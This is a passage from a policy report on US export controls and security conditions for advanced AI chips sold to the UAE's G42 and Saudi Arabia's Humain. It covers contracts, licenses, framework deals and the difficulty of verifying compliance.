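**Customer checks.** Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must establish who is using Microsoft's technology, much as a bank must know its customers, and must not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models. Chavez describes the ban more broadly, as keeping Chinese entities out altogether. Under the executives' version, a Chinese firm might still be able to run a finished model on the chips. G42 checks the customers, and Microsoft, which operates the cloud, can compare the results with what it observes there. A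 breach would expose G42 to financial penalties, and Microsoft could lose its export license, which contains a similar ban.

According to a report by the news site Semafor, cited by CSIS, the deal forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. Of the reported terms, this one most directly limits what G42 itself may do. It is also harder to check. An operator can measure how much computing a customer uses more easily than it can tell what the computing is for, and facial recognition software may look much the same whether a bank or a secret police force uses it. Microsoft would have to detect a violation and then accuse a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The known penalty is again financial. Published descriptions of the export license mention no such ban, so BIS may have no direct way to punish a breach.

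G42 must get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. Such requests were a realistic possibility, since Microsoft executives have named Turkey and Egypt as places where the partners might take the technology, and the companies announced a joint project in Kenya in May 2024. The term lets a private company make a decision that export officials usually make, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in agreeing. Because the term refers to "other" governments, it also seems to exempt the UAE's own. Sharing without permission would breach the contract, and moving chips to another country could also violate US export law.

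**Audits.** Microsoft can examine its own Azure system records without asking G42. It is less clear how far it may audit G42's customer files or G42's activities outside Azure. Microsoft says only that it has built a compliance system on industry auditing standards. Contractors to the US Defense Department also audit Microsoft-operated data centers, according to the Semafor report. They look for security gaps that China could exploit, which is different from looking for approved customers who break the rules. No one has published a separate penalty for obstructing an audit.

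Chavez reports that a joint compliance committee of Microsoft and G42 is meant to meet every quarter to review risks and check that both companies are keeping their commitments. The two are business partners, as supplier and buyer, and the committee does not publish its findings, whereas the IAEA reports on a state to the agency's other members. Any sanction for what the committee finds would have to come through the contract.

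**Penalties and arbitration.** Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It says it could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts. The size of the penalties is not public.

If G42 let a Chinese company train a model through a front company in Dubai, Microsoft would first have to notice, which is hard if the paperwork is in order. It could then cut off the account and demand a penalty. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft would need to bring a case in London, prove the breach and find assets to seize. By then the Chinese company might have finished its model, which a penalty would not undo.

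Microsoft would also have reasons to hesitate, because a public dispute would reduce the value of its stake and endanger its relationship with the company that hosts its data centers. The threat of losing its export license gives Microsoft a strong motive to prevent violations, but also some motive to quietly settle any it finds. The government can counter the second motive by requiring reports to BIS. According to G42 documents that CSIS saw, the requirements of US export licenses include notifying BIS of noncompliance.

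A G42 executive told CSIS that complying with the terms had made the company's prices too high and that it was losing customers to companies without such strict controls. The executive wanted the United States to apply the same requirements worldwide. Nuclear suppliers that adopted the full-scope condition on their own in the 1970s faced the same disadvantage.

### Removing Huawei

The contract probably doesn't include G42's best-known concession, its plan to phase out Huawei hardware. Xiao announced the plan in December 2023, as Fortune reported that month, and told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both the United States and China.

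Accounts differ on whether G42 was required to remove Huawei's equipment. FDD lists the promise to do so among the concessions the Biden administration obtained before it let Microsoft invest. GZERO Media describes the removal as part of G42's assurances to the US government, and L'Orient Today calls it a US requirement. Chavez, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classes it as a voluntary corporate decision that went beyond the assurance agreement but was influenced by geopolitics.

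These accounts can be reconciled. G42 seems to have made the promise in its talks with Washington, under heavy pressure, and the later contract with Microsoft left it out. Xiao announced the phase-out four months before the Microsoft deal, which fits this reading.

If the contract does not forbid Huawei servers, Microsoft could not take G42 to arbitration for buying them again. The US government would have to respond by refusing new export licenses or revoking existing ones. The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium also began as a voluntary policy, but a binding agreement with the United States soon followed. Apparently no binding agreement had followed G42's promise about Huawei in 2024.

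There is good evidence that G42 removed Huawei equipment. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had visited G42's facilities and watched workers remove and discard it. A G42 representative valued the scrapped Chinese hardware, from Huawei and others, at $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Another acknowledged that a sizable portion had already lost much of its value. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by Nasha Niva, gave a figure of $150 million for Huawei equipment. The larger figure covers all Chinese suppliers and may reflect original prices, which could explain much of the gap.

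It is harder to know whether G42 removed everything. Watching servers leave one building doesn't show whether others remain elsewhere. To confirm a complete removal, an inspector would need a reliable list of what G42 owned at the start and access to every site. Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty in Iraq. The Microsoft staff who witnessed the removal were also not disinterested, because Microsoft needed it to go well to get its chips.

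### Selling Chinese shares to a neighbor

G42 also sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company had willingly given up its stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in the hardware makers xFusion and Honor in November 2023. In February 2024 G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42XFund, said it had sold all its investments in China.

That July, Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate. CSIS concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment.

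If US officials feared that G42's managers would favor Chinese firms in which G42 had invested, moving the shares out of the company helps. It doesn't address the possibility that Sheikh Tahnoun, who has influence over both G42 and the company that received the shares, still has reason to care how those firms do. Minority shares do not by themselves give a Chinese company access to chips, so the transfer is evidence about loyalties, not about whether chips reach Chinese firms. CSIS also points to a Lunate fund with large holdings in Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi. This is weaker evidence because the fund tracks a stock index, so its manager does not choose the companies.

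CSIS was also suspicious because China, which has retaliated when other countries removed its equipment, did not publicly object to G42's decision. That might suggest a quiet understanding between Beijing and Abu Dhabi. The Global Times commentary of July 2026 partly ended China's silence, but it blamed Washington and treated G42 as a victim of American spying. China may simply have decided that its wider relationship with the UAE mattered more than a hardware contract. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of $82 billion in 2023 by the UAE's estimate.

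### Where the contract stops

The assurance agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates. On Chavez's reading, G42's projects that use other companies' technology therefore fall outside it, as do some that use Microsoft's technology but that Microsoft does not run.

G42 executives told CSIS that they hoped to build, alone or with other partners, 10 to 100 times as much data-center capacity as the Microsoft agreement provides for. G42 was already the largest customer of Cerebras, an American chip company, and ran one of its computing clusters in California. It had also agreed to buy chips from Qualcomm. Engineers at its subsidiary Core42 wanted software that would let customers use any supplier's chips without noticing the difference, which would make G42 less dependent on any one supplier. Microsoft's penalties do not apply to Cerebras and Qualcomm chips, which are still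 subject to export controls.

The alleged missile transfer shows another gap. According to the Financial Times' sources, G42 provided the technology to Huawei. Even if an agreement protecting Microsoft's chips and cloud services had existed in 2022, it would not necessarily have prevented the transfer.

The contract also binds only one Emirati company, G42. The state-owned telecommunications company e& launched a computing platform with Huawei in March 2022, months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, while G42 was advertising its break with China, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that extended to data centers. That October it announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. In January 2025, CSIS listed e& as the owner of 40 percent of Khazna, which builds Microsoft's data centers in the UAE. G42 owned the rest. A Huawei partner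 therefore held a large share in the company that builds the data centers housing Microsoft's chips, although owning shares in that company does not give access to the computers.

One senior Emirati strategist told CSIS that a complete break with China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers, who intended to trade with both China and the United States. Another official said the government hesitated to separate other firms from China because US rules made clear what a particular company had to do, but not what the country had to do to earn better treatment.

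That complaint is about a real weakness in binding a company. The state or the ruling family controls most of the large Emirati firms, so the UAE can move work between companies at least as easily as a state can move nuclear work out of an inspected plant. If G42 refuses a Chinese partner, another Emirati firm can accept that partner without breaching G42's contract.

### The licenses of 2024 and 2025

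Microsoft still needed export licenses before it could send advanced chips to the partnership. The government approved the first license in September 2024. One of the people who spoke to Axios for *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* gave that month, as does Chavez. L'Orient Today and others date the approval to December, but they seem to have used the date Axios published the news.

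The license requires Microsoft to keep several groups of people out of the facility:

- personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, which include China
- anyone physically in China, and anyone who works for the Chinese government or an organization with its headquarters in China
- personnel on the Entity List
- individuals under US Treasury sanctions

It also prohibits training models there for people from the embargoed countries. These duties fall on Microsoft, an American company that BIS can punish directly, so they are easier to enforce than G42's promises.

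Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that its licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. The stock was a mixture of A100s, H100s and newer H200s. The A100 is an older model, a little under a third as fast as an H100. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s in the form of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300s. Microsoft described the accompanying security conditions as "updated and stringent" but did not list them.

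| Licenses | Chips | Amount in A100 equivalents | Rough amount in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | A100, H100 and H200 | 21,500 | 6,700 |
| Trump administration, September 2025 | GB300 | 60,400 | 19,000 |
| Total | | 81,900 | 26,000 |

The total is under 4 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center in mid-2026. Running nonstop at full speed, these chips would need more than seven months to match the largest known training run, and longer in practice. The total is also well below what Microsoft planned. G42 and Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft that could together hold nearly 100,000 H100s, according to executives who spoke to CSIS. To fill them, Microsoft would need several times as many chips as it had licenses for, which left the US government with considerable leverage.

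The published conditions would not stop Microsoft or G42 from training a frontier model of their own at the site. Microsoft's business plan made this unlikely. The company wanted the chips for inference, which means running finished models for customers, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2024 that it turned away customers who wanted raw computing power for training. A haven policy could not rely on this plan, because Microsoft can change it whenever training becomes more profitable, without anyone breaching a contract or a license.

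The later approvals may also reflect more than G42's conduct. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly signed a deal with the Trump family to buy 49 percent of their cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, according to a Senate Banking Committee document. The timing does not prove that the purchase affected any chip license, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the UAE's improved access came from meeting security conditions.

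Smith said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) that Microsoft nearly ran out of computing capacity in the UAE before it received the September 2025 licenses. G42 was still waiting for its own license in early November. Smith, who sits on G42's board, expected Washington to grant one as officials learned more about the steps the company had taken, but he would not predict when.

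## Binding governments by framework deals: the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2025

While G42 waited for its license in November 2025, US officials were weighing more than the company's own conduct. Since May, they had been negotiating with the UAE government over chips, investment and security together. At the start of that year, the US government had tried a different approach, a single published rule for every country.

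### What the Diffusion Rule would have required

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The United States and 18 close allies could buy AI chips almost freely. China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau could expect to be refused. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier.

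BIS gave each middle-tier country a quota of 790 million points on its performance scale, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country had used up its quota, and then deny them. A government could double its country's quota by exchanging assurances with the United States. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without a license.

Large companies could avoid the quota by becoming validated end users, a status for companies that BIS had vetted in advance. An American company with this status could put no more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and had to keep at least half in the United States. Middle-tier companies such as G42 could also apply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts the ceiling for such a company at the equivalent of 320,000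 advanced chips through 2027. BIS set that ceiling one generation behind what it thought a company would need to train the most advanced models. The published terms of the later Gulf agreements contain no comparable limit on what a would-be haven can build for itself.

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), validated end users also had to meet security standards for ownership, supply chains, staff and cybersecurity. These included FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. The chips' owner had to apply and name every other company involved in running the site. Applicants also had to disclose dealings with the governments and militaries of embargoed countries. This disclosure might have been awkward for G42.

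The rule also covered model weights. A company would have needed a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about twice as many as the largest models of the time had used. BIS would have presumed denial if the recipient had its headquarters outside the top tier. The same control applied to weights produced abroad on American chips. If G42 had trained such a model in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to another country, but not to train the model or use it in the UAE.

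### Two general rules abandoned

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply and as the president was leaving for the Gulf. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries that it "downgraded" to a second tier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that quotas might push countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which had staked their AI plans on access to computing power, toward Chinese and open-source technology.

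BIS promised a replacement. By early 2026 it had drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, with requirements that depended on the size of the purchase, according to leaks summarized in a Fudan University analysis. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

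In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the earlier Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that had to be submitted to Congress, which Commerce had never done (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and warned exporters that the government has five years to pursue a violation.

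### A rule for everyone or a bargain with each

Abu Dhabi complained that the UAE did not know how to earn better treatment and that G42's competitors faced looser terms. A published rule would have addressed both complaints. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could at least see how to double its quota, and every large buyer in the middle tier could read the same security standards.

But the tiers were crude, and the middle one also included Switzerland and Israel. Chavez reports that partners objected because the US government did not explain whether it had excluded them for political, technical or precautionary reasons. A country that didn't know why it was in a tier could hardly work its way out. In talks with a single country, American officials could ask it to fix a specific problem, such as Huawei equipment in its data centers.

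Separate talks also made the number of chips negotiable, and it grew very quickly. Each buyer can hold out for the best terms any earlier buyer got, and when the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether two buyers accepted the same conditions. FDD (2026) identifies another problem, well beyond the Gulf, arguing that by canceling enforcement, the Commerce Department partly suspended controls on sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

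A general rule seems better than individual deals for preventing havens, because developers can go to whichever country has the loosest terms, and a deal with the UAE does not bind Malaysia. But companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, so there is no evidence on whether its quotas would have survived pressure from buyers and the American companies that wanted to supply them.

### The UAE agreement of May 2025

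During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The fullest official description, the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, presents it as a framework between governments with three main parts: a very large data-center campus, investment in both directions, and common rules for protecting the technology.

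The common rules go further beyond the Microsoft contract than any other part of the deal. Chavez reports that the UAE made broad commitments to adopt national security protocols compatible with American ones, particularly to prevent diversion. A promise from the state could in principle cover e&, the telecommunications company that kept working with Huawei, and any other Emirati firm that had signed nothing. As of October 2025, the governments had not settled the detailed conditions or how to enforce them. The public descriptions do not specify a law the UAE must pass, a deadline or a consequence for failing to act.

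The plans for the campus are much more definite. It is to cover 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi and draw 5 gigawatts, more than four times what the world's largest data center drew in mid-2026. Its centerpiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. G42 pays for and owns the site, and Chavez expects American companies to run the AI systems inside. He estimates the cost at about $14.4 billion. The embassy expects the first 500 megawatts of the campus to come online in 2026.

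No official text gives the number of chips. *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, reported that the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42. Chavez expects the other 400,000 to go to American companies operating in the UAE. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Greenlight Millions of NVIDIA's Most Cutting-Edge AI Chips* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the arrangement would run from 2025 through 2027 and possibly to 2030. That would mean up to 1.5 million chips by the end of 2027, with up to 300,000 of them for G42.

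The Diffusion Rule's basic quota for the UAE was 50,000 H100s, which are slower than the chips in the deal, though validated companies could have imported more. Bloomberg's sources said that the Trump administration's own plan, at one point before the president's trip, was for around 100,000 chips a year. Under the reported final terms, G42's one-fifth share alone is that large.

In return, the UAE was to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received. It had already promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years, but had not broken the sum down into projects. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would match in the United States whatever it built at home.

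This resembles the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States, except that the UAE agreement's requirement applies to money instead of computing power. Emirati money spent on American power plants or factories might satisfy it without adding any chips to an American data center.

### The Saudi agreement and Humain

Saudi Arabia launched Humain during the same presidential tour but did not sign an AI agreement with the United States for another six months. On November 19, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in Washington (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025)). The State Department's summary, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia*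 (2025), lists things to buy or build: advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and "high-value investments".

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the crown prince's visit describes an AI memorandum of understanding, apparently the same arrangement, that gives Saudi Arabia access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", but it does not explain how the technology would be protected. It also announces that Saudi Arabia had raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

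The fact sheet mentions neither China nor Huawei, and it contains no Saudi pledge to remove or avoid Huawei equipment. Chavez expected the licenses for Saudi Arabia to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel. This would keep Huawei servers out of the licensed data centers but would not affect Huawei's other business in the kingdom. Fortune (2025) noted that the oil company Aramco had spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Running a Chinese model does not send American technology to China, but Aramco's preferences have mattered more since it bought 49 percent of Humain in 2026.

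Humain's plans with American companies are similar in scale to the UAE's. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of capacity with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, beginning with 18,000. On the day of the November agreement, Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

Humain has also made deals with several of Nvidia's competitors. AMD agreed to a $10 billion project for 500 megawatts over five years, and later to a joint venture with Humain and Cisco for up to a gigawatt by 2030. Qualcomm is to supply chips for 200 megawatts, and Humain has a partnership with the chip startup Groq. These companies are all American, so spreading orders among them gives Humain more bargaining power over prices but little over the US government. Like Nvidia's chips, theirs need a license from BIS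 if they are fast enough.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, agreed in May to invest more than $5 billion with Humain in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. In November, Amazon expanded the plan to as many as 150,000 AI chips, including Nvidia's and its own, for training and inference (*AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure*, 2025).

The agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI bears most directly on havens. Humain and xAI plan a network of data centers centered on a site of more than 500 megawatts, and xAI is to be Humain's partner in running the first 18,000 Nvidia chips. Humain's release, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, states that the computing power will support training of future Grok models. Grok 4 was the largest known training run as of mid-2026, so this is a plan for an American developer to do frontier training in the Gulf. US law could bind xAI in Saudi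 Arabia more easily than it could bind a Saudi developer, but Washington would need Saudi cooperation to restrict training there.

### Who runs the computers

These projects differ a good deal in who could stop a customer from misusing the chips, though announcements tend to present them all as American technology in Gulf buildings. Chavez compared four of them in October 2025, and the table adds the approvals and the Saudi agreement that followed.

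| Project | Who operates the computers | Who owns the site | Security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, UAE | Microsoft | G42 | The assurance agreement between the two companies, plus conditions on Microsoft's licenses |
| Stargate UAE | American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle, as Chavez expects; G42 runs the building | G42 | No assurance agreement announced; the US–UAE framework deal and license conditions |
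| Amazon–Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs its own models | Not public | No company agreement published; the US–Saudi framework deal and export controls |
| Nvidia–Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain, with xAI as partner for the first cluster | Humain | No company agreement published; the US–Saudi framework deal and license conditions |

Nvidia sells the chips and software but Humain runs them, so Nvidia cannot suspend an account in Riyadh as Microsoft can in Abu Dhabi. If Humain let a forbidden customer train a model, the United States would have to learn of it from Humain's reports, from inspections if the license allows them, or from intelligence. Chavez rates this project the highest of the four for Saudi autonomy and for the risk that its use drifts from American expectations.

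He also describes a weakness of licensing each shipment separately. Suppose a data center starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra power and cooling, and later another building on the same campus. Each step looks minor and may comply with the rules. But after several steps, the site can do things that no US official has assessed, because nobody reviewed the campus as a whole. The Diffusion Rule's ceilings would have caught some of this, since they counted a company's total in each country.

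### Approvals in installments

The US government released the promised chips in installments, which in principle are a good way to enforce conditions. The seller approves a first batch, checks how the buyer uses it and approves the next only if the buyer has kept its promises. A buyer that has received 35,000 of an expected 100,000 chips could still lose the other 65,000 by breaking those promises.

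In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, the first such licenses since President Trump took office, and that none were for G42. Microsoft's September licenses were probably among them. A US official said the approvals came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. People familiar with the matter said the timing of further licenses would depend partly on how those plans developed. By then, some Emirati officials were frustrated with the pace.

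On November 19, hours after the Saudi agreement, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That was 35 percent of G42's reported yearly share of 100,000 chips and about 6 percent of the 600,000 chips Humain had announced that same day. The 6 percent figure somewhat understates how much of Humain's export need the license covered, because some of the 600,000 chips were for data centers in the United States and needed no export approval.

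In terms of electricity, 35,000 chips would take up around a tenth of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt. That estimate is based on Humain's later plan to fit about 27,000 chips into 84 megawatts, a little over 300 per megawatt. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, assumes 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which would make the share 7 percent.

The approvals were small compared with the plans, but either company could attempt to train a frontier model with its first installment alone, if it had the engineers and the license allowed it. At the speed of an H100, 35,000 chips running nonstop would match the largest known training run in about five and a half months. A GB300 is more than twice as fast, so the same number of them would take less than three months, though real training runs take longer because chips idle.

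Deliveries came slowly, and the U.S. government set no public timetable between approval and shipment. The Middle East Institute criticized this because advanced chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed the first delivery to the UAE in May 2026, six months after the approval, without saying how many chips it included.

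By then the war with Iran was also delaying construction. Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had threatened the Stargate campus in a video. Just Security's analysts saw signs in satellite images that work on the campus was continuing. They estimate that even a six-month delay, with somewhat higher building and insurance costs, would make a data center in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

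G42 had received only this first batch when BIS lifted the license requirement for named Emirati recipients in July 2026. The United States therefore gave up approving chip exports in installments before completing one round with G42.

### The "rigorous" requirements

The Commerce Department made its November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that officials were still working out the requirements when they announced the approvals, or at least still explaining them to the buyers.

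The conditions in the G42 and Humain licenses have never been published. The best outside guide is the list of conditions that Chavez expected a month earlier: a ban on Chinese technology and personnel, logs of how the chips are used, records that auditors can check, and a right for the United States to inspect. Some of the conditions on Microsoft's license are known, and they suggest similar terms. But nobody outside the governments and companies involved can confirm which of the conditions Chavez expected ended up in the G42 and Humain licenses.

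Several things that would matter for a haven policy remain secret:

- whether G42 and Humain accepted the same terms
- whether a Chinese customer may use the chips over a network for anything short of training
- whether there is any limit on the size of the models that the companies themselves may train
- who inspects, how often, and what happens after a violation

Some of the demand for publication comes from supporters of the deals. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman strongly favors selling chips to the Gulf but calls the requirement a "vague mandate". He argues that public standards would let companies invest with more confidence and show other countries what they must do to qualify. Details of a data center's defenses, such as the layout of its server rooms, can legitimately be kept secret because they would help an attacker, but that hardly justifies withholding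 whether there is a limit on training.

### Was investment pressed harder than security?

Bloomberg reported that some Trump administration officials considered the security conditions in the May agreement too vague for chips going to a region with close ties to Beijing. They also felt that the United States had not got enough in return for raising the yearly number of chips from 100,000 to 500,000, especially on matters related to China. Just Security adds that the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

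The public record mostly supports them. The investment terms set a dollar-for-dollar ratio, and officials tied the timing of licenses to those terms. The security terms had no published measure, and no approval is known to have followed an inspection. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), Al Otaiba welcomed the November licenses and listed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy, chip factories and minerals. On security, he promised a new "Gold Standard" but gave no details. The secret conditions may be much stricter than the public ones. Even so, a buyer that sees licenses arrive after investment plans will learn to speed up its investments.

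Investment can also weaken the seller's bargaining position. Chavez warns that Gulf money is helping to fund American AI companies, which may then lobby for their investors' priorities or avoid confronting those investors. The US government will find it harder to cut off the UAE if it has counted on the $1.4 trillion the UAE promised to invest.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered the security criticism by saying that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. This fits the reported four-fifths share, and it is a serious answer to concerns about leakage because BIS can punish American operators directly.

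It applies less to G42's fifth of the chips, because 100,000 advanced chips a year would be more than enough for a frontier training run. It does not apply to Saudi Arabia, where no one has reported a similar split and Humain itself was to run the Nvidia project.

Sacks also argued that the Biden administration's restrictions had driven Gulf states toward China, and that selling to them "boxes China out". Huawei had been looking for customers in the UAE, offering a few thousand of its Ascend 910B chips, which were a generation old, and remote access to better systems in China. Sacks and his allies took this as a reason to move faster, while other officials thought a company able to offer only a few thousand old chips was not much of a competitor. On the 2025 evidence, those officials were right about the quantities. A buyer that wanted hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could not get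 them elsewhere, so the United States could probably have asked for more on security without losing the sale.

### Humain at the end of 2026

The UAE was released from licensing but Saudi Arabia was not, so Humain is still buying under the 2025 arrangements. Some of its computing power is running. In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system built on AMD's MI355X chips was live and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" (TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon's ordinary cloud service for Saudi Arabia, which is separate from the AI Zone, was also ready to launch that year.

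In October, Humain and Nvidia announced the 84-megawatt expansion, with about 27,000 chips. Installation was to begin in the fourth quarter of 2026 with chips from the GB300's generation and continue in 2027 with the newer Vera Rubin systems, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer is to take 50 of the 84 megawatts (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). That would leave capacity for roughly 11,000 chips to Humain and its other customers.

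Humain may soon need more licenses. Its first Nvidia cluster and the expansion total 45,000 chips (18,000 and 27,000), which is 10,000 more than the November 2025 approval covered, and each Vera Rubin chip should count as more than one GB300. The AMD system may also count against the allowance. The gap may be smaller if Humain's American partners hold their own licenses for some of the chips. The Commerce Department has announced no further approval for Humain.

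Humain is preparing to buy chips. In November 2026 it signed financing agreements worth $667 million with a Saudi state infrastructure fund to pay for chips, substations and grid connections. It aims to have 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity by 2030. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) also reports that the Public Investment Fund now owns 51 percent of the company and Aramco owns 49 percent.

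American politics may slow it down. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that congressional leaders of both parties pushed for stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance, including checks on how buyers use the chips.

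## Checking that the conditions are kept

Some ways a buyer can break the conditions on AI chips leave much less evidence than others. Shipping the chips out of the country leaves empty slots in a rack, while renting them to a banned customer leaves no physical trace in the data center. Anyone enforcing the Gulf conditions would have to check six things.

| What has to be true | Who can check | How | What could get past |
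|---|---|---|---|
| The chips are still there | The operator, the manufacturer, BIS | Counts by serial number, location signals | Dummy equipment, swapped labels |
| Customers are who they claim to be | The operator | Checks on identity, ownership and payment | Front companies |
| No banned user has remote access | The operator | Login and usage records | Borrowed accounts, resale |
| No one can copy the model weights | The operator, outside security testers | Encryption, isolation, test attacks | State hackers, insiders, people with access to the building |
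| Banned equipment and staff stay out | The operator, inspectors | Inventories, background checks | Subcontractors, remote support |
| The site has not outgrown its approval | BIS, in principle | Totals of chips and power for the whole campus | Many small additions |

In most cases the company that runs the computers is also the main source of evidence about whether it is following the rules.

### Who has looked inside

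Few outsiders have seen the Gulf data centers. The best published account comes from four researchers at CSIS, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, who visited the UAE in October 2024 and toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. The UAE embassy in Washington suggested and helped arrange some of their meetings. The Emirati government paid for travel and hotels for some members of the delegation, while RAND paid for its own. CSIS states that the UAE did not fund the research or have input into the text.

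G42 and Microsoft told the researchers that the site's controls matched ordinary US commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this but could not fully verify it. A tour lets visitors confirm physical security, such as guards and locked doors, but not who has logged in to the systems.

G42 also showed them documents listing its controls. Some, such as excluding companies on the Entity List, allowing inspections and keeping records, came from US export licenses. G42 said it had voluntarily added over 100 controls from SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also made closer checks on customers who train frontier models.

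A hundred controls is far fewer than the roughly 400 that FedRAMP High, the standard the Diffusion Rule would have required, draws from the same catalog. CSIS thought that many of G42's measures were standard for commercial data centers and that it could not judge their value without far more technical detail.

Talal Al Kaissi, an executive at G42's cloud unit, Core42, told The National (2024) that the company had "invested heavily" for eight to twelve months in an environment that would give others confidence in its compliance. G42 now calls its controlled system the Regulated Technology Environment and says it screens staff, restricts physical and network access, logs activity and keeps regulated chips separate. A November press release carried by Medianet (2025) describes the system as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. That wording does not make clear whether BIS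 inspected the working system or only accepted its design.

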